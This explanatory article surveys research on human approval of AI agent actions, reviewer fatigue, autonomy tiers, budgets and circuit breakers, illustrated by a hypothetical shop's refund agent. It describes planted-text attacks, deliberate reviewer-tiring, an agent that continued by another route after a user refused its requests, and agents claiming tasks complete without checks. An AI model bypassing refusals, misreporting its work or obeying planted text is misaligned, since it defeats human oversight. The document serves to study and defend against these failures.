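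The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and people paid to finish a coding study have a reason to click through the prompts. They might have checked a command more carefully if it could erase their employer's database. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. Anthropic sells auto mode and used the result to justify making it the default. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment also tested only one kind of prompt, a command in a coding tool, which is very different from a $250 refund shown next to both of the customer's charges.

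Willison wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection that Anthropic published alongside the experiment. The experiment on human reviewers also deserves to be repeated by someone with no commercial interest in the result. Its weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure measures how often people catch a bad command in a stream of routine ones, not how often they notice danger in general.

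### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. The model separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

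The first figure shows that serious harm gets past people who approve actions by hand, but the difference between the two figures isn't evidence that auto mode prevented any. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users who turned it on may have been doing different work from those who didn't. For example, someone changing a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was risky.

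Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. These totals are invented, but they are consistent with the published percentages. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions would show which mode leads to less harm.

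Refusal rates are similarly hard to interpret. Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier figure. A 3% refusal rate would be right if 3% of the requests were bad, but it is suspicious because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Users may often reject a plan just to request changes, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Even so, the contrast suggests that people haven't stopped reading altogether. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. Permission prompts can appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the user has to work out what a command would do each time.

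### When more requests make an agent less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more calls could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, `r`, is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on `n`, the number of the request in that person's queue:

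```text
r(n) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, n − C))
```

`C` is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before tiring. After that, reliability falls by `s` with each request until it reaches a floor, `r_min`. Turan sets `s` to 0.02 and `r_min` to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 70% at the 40th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

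A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run or a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. 83 of the actions needed approval or blocking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
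|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending all actions to reviewers was worse than sending about two-thirds of them. The miss rates were high because the actions were difficult and the guard was weak, so they are poor evidence about ordinary work. The overall pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan states that the fatigue is simulated, not measured.

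Turan's opening example compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500. Suppose the shop's agent makes 500 calls a day, one of them dangerous, and that the manager has a capacity of 25. If the manager has to review all 500, and the dangerous call could come at any point in the day, the chance of catching it is the average reliability:

```text
requests 1–25:     25 × 1.0              =  25.0
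requests 26–65:    falling from 0.98 to 0.2 =  23.6
requests 66–500:  435 × 0.2              =  87.0

(25.0 + 23.6 + 87.0) / 500 = 27%
```

If the shop's rules send the manager only five calls, the manager is fresh and catches the dangerous one whenever it is among them. Sending five calls is therefore safer than sending all 500 if the rules select the dangerous call more than 27% of the time. Five calls chosen at random would include it only 1% of the time, so the advantage depends on how well the rules select calls. A rule that sends every refund over $100 would send the manager a planted $3,800 refund but miss a planted $38 one.

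The model assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, but Anthropic's testers made mistakes even when fresh. As a rough correction, suppose the manager catches 17% of dangerous calls in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The chance of catching the dangerous call is then about 6% with 500 requests and 17% with five. Fewer requests help, but the manager would still approve five out of six dangerous calls on a day with only five requests, so the shop would also have to change what the manager sees.

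An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action follows a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26% of them, the attack kept failing until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. In the shop, a planted log line could lead the agent to request dozens of pointless restarts and then the refund the attacker wanted.

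### How people review agents at work

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed to public GitHub projects in 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the earliest tenth of each person's reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%.

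Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly. They can't rule out that the agents improved, since better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments.

Many users stop reviewing altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved real harm, 49 demonstrated an attack on an agent, and 83 described a flaw without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled the causes with an agent's help and checked its output by hand.

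User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, often because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

In most of the 80 cases, the danger went unnoticed because nobody was looking. Zhong and colleagues blame the volume of prompts, which can reach hundreds in one session. The study can't show how often review fails, because people rarely publicly report the dangerous commands they refused.

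For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people seem to save their attention for requests they consider risky.

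That is encouraging for an approval tier limited to serious actions, although people may overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore infer preferences that users don't have.

Even a careful reviewer who refuses a call may not prevent its effect, because the agent may achieve it another way. One interviewee was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The rules behind the permission prompt therefore need to cover alternative routes as well.

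In a survey published in November, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was too small to be reliable, so a company can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also read permission prompts. A command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code they review.

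Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish a cause, but it gives little support to the idea that warning reviewers about past incidents will make them attentive.

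Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions, including destructive commands, without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs.

### Rules that users write for themselves

People who decide badly when a prompt interrupts them might decide better in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of email, travel and banking. The user's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private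 messages.

The first group decided whether each action could run. In the second group, a model let eight required actions run and sent the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote a standing rule, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

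| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules first, then the person | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that wrote rules had the weakest protection. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never take a particular action, but an "ask" rule led to a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

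Yan can't explain why people who had written rules approved more. Their shortfall against the group that decided on everything remained statistically significant after correction, but their shortfall against the model-assisted group did not. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, although the original, randomly assigned participants gave a similar result. The participants' decisions had no real consequences, and not all the overreach was dangerous. For example, most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

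In the second group, the model flagged every case of overreach, but participants still approved 46% of them. Automatically blocking all ten flagged actions would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, along with three actions that the user needed. In Anthropic's experiment, people likewise approved most of what the automated reviewer would have blocked. If the shop already knows that an action should never run, asking a manager about it can only weaken the protection.

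### Clearer and better-timed requests

The first group blocked nearly 60% of the overreach, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers did. Its members saw only 18 prompts, which were written in plain language and included the recipient or amount, and they knew what the assistant was supposed to be doing. Defenders of human review can argue that the usual prompt is at fault rather than the people who answer it.

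*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested that argument. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

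The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on malicious requests. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, which showed progressively more:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
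| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last interface showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so reviewers still had to check the action against the instructions. They approved unsafe requests less than half as often as with the short description, but their approvals of harmless requests also fell by about six percentage points.

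Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. With 20 people per interface, the adjusted difference from the log could plausibly range from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of four. Half the requests were also malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. A manager who hasn't seen a bad request for a month may read the same screen less carefully.

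Better information about an action can also make human review unnecessary. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files an agent used to create others. When the monitor blocked actions without human review, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions in 120 attacks, down from 52, and finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The researchers would let the monitor decide the cases it can and send people those where it lacks evidence. This seems a better use of a manager's time than reviewing cases the monitor can decide.

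The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that people who discover an agent's mistake tend to go back through its steps, correct the error and redo what followed. Their system uses this pattern to calculate where to pause in a long task to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, tasks with these pauses took 13.54% less time than tasks checked only at the end, and 39 participants preferred the earlier checks. The study shows that well-placed pauses need not slow people down, but it did not measure whether they help people catch more dangerous actions.

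Zhong and colleagues would have users do most of their checking after the agent finishes. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed them, and interrupts earlier only for access that nobody can undo, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the harmful changes looked like part of the job, so the user's final review was the only remaining protection. That review would show which files had changed, which is easier to judge than a command, but a long list of changes can tire people too.

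### What the rules leave for the reviewer

Most of these proposals filter actions before a person reviews them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones run, and the person decides on the rest. This reduces the number of requests the person sees and also changes the mix, because the rules have already handled the actions they identify as dangerous or low-risk.

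In the earlier example, 20 of an agent's 10,000 calls are overreach, and auto mode blocks about 17 of them along with 40 harmless calls. If a person reviews every call, one in 500 is bad. If they review only the 57 blocked calls, about 30% are bad. If they instead review the calls that auto mode allowed, they have to find three or four bad ones among more than 9,900, which is nearly impossible for anyone who gets tired.

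The experiments with human reviewers fit the idea that people do better when bad requests are common:

| Experiment | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands in a coding tool | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

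The people, the dangers and the screens all differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. It does suggest that Anthropic's 13.6% came from an especially bad arrangement, in which one dangerous command appears among dozens of routine ones.

Filtering also has drawbacks. The reviewer never sees a dangerous call that an allow rule permits, and deny rules leave only the harder decisions for review. Once the shop's policy refuses every attempt to delete a live volume, the manager is left to judge requests such as $250 refunds that may not be genuine. These decisions take more time and information, which is another reason to keep their number small.

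The shop can set a maximum load for each reviewer in advance, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Above that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should rotate between tasks and have the expertise to judge what they are approving. A manager who knows the payment system is a better choice to review large refunds than whichever employee is at the keyboard.

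There is still a good case for asking a person about rare, high-stakes actions. Anthropic recommends this for risky changes to live systems, despite the discouraging results of its own experiment. If the shop's agent requests two large refunds a day, a careful check takes a few minutes and is worth making even if it catches only some of the bad ones. But none of these experiments tested a reviewer who sees a few requests a day, has verified facts on the screen and is accountable for any loss, so the evidence against constant prompts is much stronger than the evidence for rare ones.

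The shop can gather some of that evidence itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known-bad requests into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The shop could add a fake $250 refund request for an order the customer paid for only once, and make sure no money moves if the manager approves it. If the manager approves most of the fake requests, the shop should treat large refunds as if nobody were checking them and lower the limit that the payment system enforces.

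## When should an agent's autonomy rise or fall?

Careless reviewers are one reason to change the agent's refund limit, and the agent's own record may be another. If the agent proposes only correct refunds for a year, the shop may want to raise the limit, though people disagree about whether the record should count.

On one view, an action's tier depends on its consequences, regardless of the agent's record. AWS sorts actions this way, by impact and reversibility, which good behaviour doesn't change. Deleting the orders volume would do as much damage after ten years of faultless work as on the first day. Fixed tiers are also easy to audit, and an attacker can't gain permissions by having a hijacked agent behave well for a month.

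On the other view, an agent earns autonomy through evidence and loses it when the evidence weakens. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, compares this to a new employee, who usually starts with supervised or reversible work and gets more responsibility after showing good judgement. A fixed tier can keep a manager checking $150 refunds long after the checks have stopped finding mistakes. It also stays the same when the shop should be more cautious, such as after changing models.

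### How users change autonomy now

Individual users already adjust their agents' autonomy, mostly without formal evidence. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, and compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. In this study, a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

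| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

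Growing trust could also explain the gradual rise in auto-approval. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so more trust may have been justified there. But users may also have switched off prompts they had stopped reading. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts and took a while to change the setting.

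The interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. When users did interrupt, they supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The article's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so.

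The two groups may also differ in more than experience. The comparison covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750, the point at which auto-approval passed 40%. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Trust, habit and a change in supervision probably all contributed, but the study can't separate them because it didn't measure whether experienced users caught more harmful actions. Interrupting works well when an agent is editing files that the user can restore, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which a single request deleted. The figures also predate August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so a session without approval prompts no longer shows that the user chose to remove them.

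### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with probability `p`, independently of the others. The chance of `n` correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on `p` is the failure rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
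```

If the agent proposes two refunds a day above its current limit, the shop would need this long to establish each rate:

| Refunds with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15 days |
| 300 | 1% | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 41 years |

A record showing that at most 1% of an agent's actions fail can justify autonomy for some actions but not others. If the agent issues $100 refunds, errors at that rate cost the shop no more than $1 per refund on average. If it deletes data and a mistake would lose the shop's orders, at a cost of $500,000, the same rate would mean an average loss of up to $5,000 per deletion. To bring that down to $1, the shop would have to show a failure rate below one in 500,000, which would take about 1.5 million deletions without an error. Operators should therefore set the highest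 autonomy tier for each action by the harm an error could cause, and use the agent's record only to decide how close to that tier it may work.

The calculation assumes that the shop notices every failure. If it notices only a share `d` of them, the upper limit becomes 3/(d × n). The paid testers in Anthropic's August experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers noticed bad refunds at that rate, 300 refunds with no error noticed would show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and the shop would need about 2,200 such refunds to show that it is below 1%. The shop should therefore check refunds against the payment records rather than rely on a manager's approvals.

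A clean record is also weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks. If no customer planted instructions in a delivery note during those 300 refunds, the shop hasn't learned how the agent would respond to such instructions.

### Permissions that lapse with their evidence

Shajari's scheme, published in November, ties an agent's permissions to evidence that the system keeps re-evaluating. A person or organisation first sets a ceiling, the most the agent may do. The system then calculates how much of that is justified at the moment:

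1. It collects evidence, such as test results and monitoring records.
2. It keeps the evidence that is both valid (still genuine and unexpired) and applicable (gathered under conditions that still hold).
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example that the model is good enough for live trading.
4. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims and grants permissions up to the ceiling.

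Shajari defines five autonomy levels for a trading agent. They are unrelated to Zheng and colleagues' A1 to A5.

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Observe only |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose orders, but not carry them out |
| A2 | Carry out an order after a person approves it |
| A3 | Trade alone within set limits |
| A4 | Trade alone and delegate limited authority to other agents |

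An agent can lose a permission when the evidence behind it stops applying, even if the agent hasn't changed. In one of Shajari's examples, a piece of evidence supports claims about the model and the trading strategy only while the market is no more than mildly unusual, the agent runs model M1, and market data is at most 30 seconds old. In a crash, the evidence is still genuine, but it doesn't show that the agent can trade safely under the new conditions, so the policy may withdraw the permission that depended on it.

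If the system approves an order just before the agent's authority changes, the order could still go out under the old authority. Shajari therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the agent's limit falls before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42 and the enforcement point rejects the old approval.

Shajari tested the scheme with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, but in a normal market the policy let the agent trade alone (A3) only up to $10,000. When the test changed the market to an unfamiliar state, the system reduced the agent to A1 with a $1,000 limit and removed live trading. The system restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. It ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme, and it rejected an outdated approval before the order reached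 the broker.

Policy made a large difference, so the evidence alone doesn't determine how much autonomy an agent should have. With the same evidence and the same change in the market, a more tolerant policy left the agent at A3, with live trading and a $5,000 limit.

These tests show that the software follows its rules. Shajari supplied each change directly, so the tests don't show how quickly a real monitor would notice a crash or whether the rules prevent losses. They also cover only the loss and recovery of permissions the agent already had. For promotion to a higher level, which is still a proposal, Shajari would require separate evidence for each kind of permission, because good analysis doesn't prove that an agent can execute trades. Shajari would also let demotion happen faster than promotion.

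### Evidence gates for coding agents

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a similar approach for coding agents. Their system treats an agent's statement that a task is complete as a claim, and looks for an independent check that ran after the agent's last edit. An agent would have to meet a set of requirements, which they call a gate, before it reached each level:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
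|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report to the user on how much work has no check |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step | Every claim of completion has a check or a warning, and no credentials leak into the records |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A record of exactly which file versions passed between them, and checks behind at least 95% of completed claims |
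| L4 | Merge and release code within a policy | Signed records of where each piece of code came from, independent tests of the results, and automatic demotion if performance falls |

An agent would earn an autonomy level for one class of task at a time. It would lose that level automatically if a measure crossed its threshold in live work or repeated test runs, for example because a new model left more work unchecked.

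Khan and K S have tested only how to gather the evidence. They analysed 45 coding sessions in which one developer, Khan, used Copilot in VS Code. They estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check in between.

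Only 42.2% of the completed items had therefore been checked, far below the 95% that Khan and K S propose for L3. Even that share may overstate how much work was verified, because the prototype detects that a test ran but not whether it passed. It also misses checks that the developer made outside the agent, and one person's sessions are weak evidence about other teams. The prototype can't enforce a level, so the gates and the automatic demotion remain proposals. Still, the measurements give a strong reason not to promote an agent based on its own reports.

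### Why a new model or tool weakens the record

The 3/n calculation assumes a constant failure rate. A new model has its own failure rate, and on the day of the switch the shop has not yet seen it handle any refunds. The old record is still useful for judging the harness and the difficulty of the work. The new model may be better on average, but it can fail on refunds the old one handled correctly.

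A new tool can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. If the shop gives its agent a tool for reading customer emails, planted text has another way to reach the agent. If it adds a tool for issuing store credit, the agent has to make a kind of decision that its old record doesn't cover. Shajari treats changes to prompts, stored memory and learned skills the same way, although old evidence can still count if its stated conditions cover the change.

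The shop could store the model version, system prompt, tool list and refund rules with its refund record. If any of them changed, the gateway would restore the lower limit until someone reviewed the evidence.

Waiting five months after every update would make promotion nearly pointless, since the next update might arrive first. Khan and K S suggest replaying identical tasks on the old and new versions. The shop could run 300 past refund requests through the new model in its test copy, where no money moves, and compare the results with the correct refunds. This is quick but gives weaker evidence than live use. Shajari notes that success in simulated trading doesn't show how an agent will handle real losses or a failing broker, and that an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

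### One promotion and one demotion

The shop's agent can refund up to $100 on its own, at most ten times a day. The owner is willing to raise the limit to $250 if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the agent's refunds between $100 and $250 are wrong. The owner writes down this condition before the count begins.

For five months, a manager approves these refunds as before, and an accountant later compares each proposal with the payment records. The count includes proposals that the manager refused, because leaving out errors the manager caught would make the agent look more reliable than it is. After 300 proposals with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%, and the owner raises the agent's refund limit to $250. Errors should then cost at most $2.50 per refund on average, which is probably less than the cost of the manager's time.

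However, the worst-case daily cost has risen from $1,000 to $2,500, for ten refunds of $250. The owner therefore also caps unapproved refunds at a total of $1,000 a day. The engineers have to change both the policy engine's data and the cap on the agent's payment credential.

After another 100 refunds in this range, the accountant finds that the agent sent $240 to a customer who had paid only once. With one failure in `n` runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/n, so one failure in 400 gives 1.2%. This exceeds the owner's threshold, so the refund limit immediately returns to $100. If the gateway has already allowed a $180 refund but the payment system hasn't sent it, the refund now has to wait for approval.

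The agent can regain the higher limit after 75 more correct proposals, which would bring its record to one failure in 475 and take a little over five weeks. The shop shouldn't restart the count at zero after each error and wait for 300 correct refunds in a row, because even an agent that fails 2% of the time would eventually produce such a run by luck. If engineers fix the error by changing the prompt or the tools, they have to decide how much of the old record still applies.

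### Budgets and circuit breakers

An accountant may find an error weeks after it happens, but budgets and circuit breakers can withdraw an agent's permission within seconds, without anyone judging whether a particular action was wrong.

A budget limits how much an agent can use before it has to stop, such as $1,000 of refunds a day or 50 calls per task. The gateway should subtract each refund from the budget before sending it. Otherwise, if the agent has spent $950 and requests two $40 refunds at the same moment, each appears to fit and the total reaches $1,030. A daily budget still allows losses of up to $30,000 in a 30-day month, so the shop needs a monthly budget too. However, a budget will also stop the agent on a busy day, even if every refund is correct.

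A circuit breaker counts signs of trouble and blocks further actions when the count reaches a threshold. Auto mode works this way when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. Repeated denials can mean that an agent is under attack, has misunderstood its task or keeps looking for a way around a rule, or that the rule is too strict. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions had at least one denial from auto mode. A circuit breaker with a threshold of one denial would have interrupted all of those sessions.

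Failed repairs are another useful signal for lowering autonomy. In staging, the shop's agent can restart a service without approval. If it restarts the checkout service twice in an hour and the service still fails its health check, the breaker opens and a third restart needs a person's approval. The gateway should keep the count for each service, not for each conversation, so that the agent can't reset it by starting a new conversation.

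In ordinary software, a circuit breaker often lets a trial request through after a delay, because an overloaded service may have recovered by then. An agent that has misunderstood the fault won't necessarily improve with time, so a person should review what happened before closing the breaker.

Breakers miss actions that succeed when they shouldn't. The planted $38 refund causes no denial and no failed repair, so only the budget would limit a series of such refunds. An attacker can also open a breaker by planting text that makes the agent request forbidden actions. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack and suggests limiting the response to the affected tasks or resources. If the problem involves refunds, the shop can hold refunds for approval and still let the agent read logs.

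### Who may change a tier

The agent must not be able to raise its own tier, whether to finish a task or on an attacker's behalf. Shajari lets an agent ask for more authority, but not decide whether the evidence is sufficient or change the ceiling. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the evidence. In the shop, the count of correct refunds should come from the payment system's and the accountant's records, and the agent should have no write access to either.

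The agent may safely lower its own autonomy by stopping to ask. The Decoder reports that 11% of Claude Code's pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, but considers this a supplement to permission systems, not a replacement.

People also need limits on which tiers they can change. In the shop, the person responsible for refund losses should decide whether to raise the refund limit. Any manager, the budget or the circuit breaker should be able to lower it immediately, because lowering it by mistake usually only adds some approvals.

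Restoring a permission automatically is reasonable when an outside condition caused the demotion and the system can measure that the condition has ended, as with the market in Shajari's test. After a wrong refund, the owner should decide whether to restore the permission, because a few days without another error don't show that anyone has found the cause.
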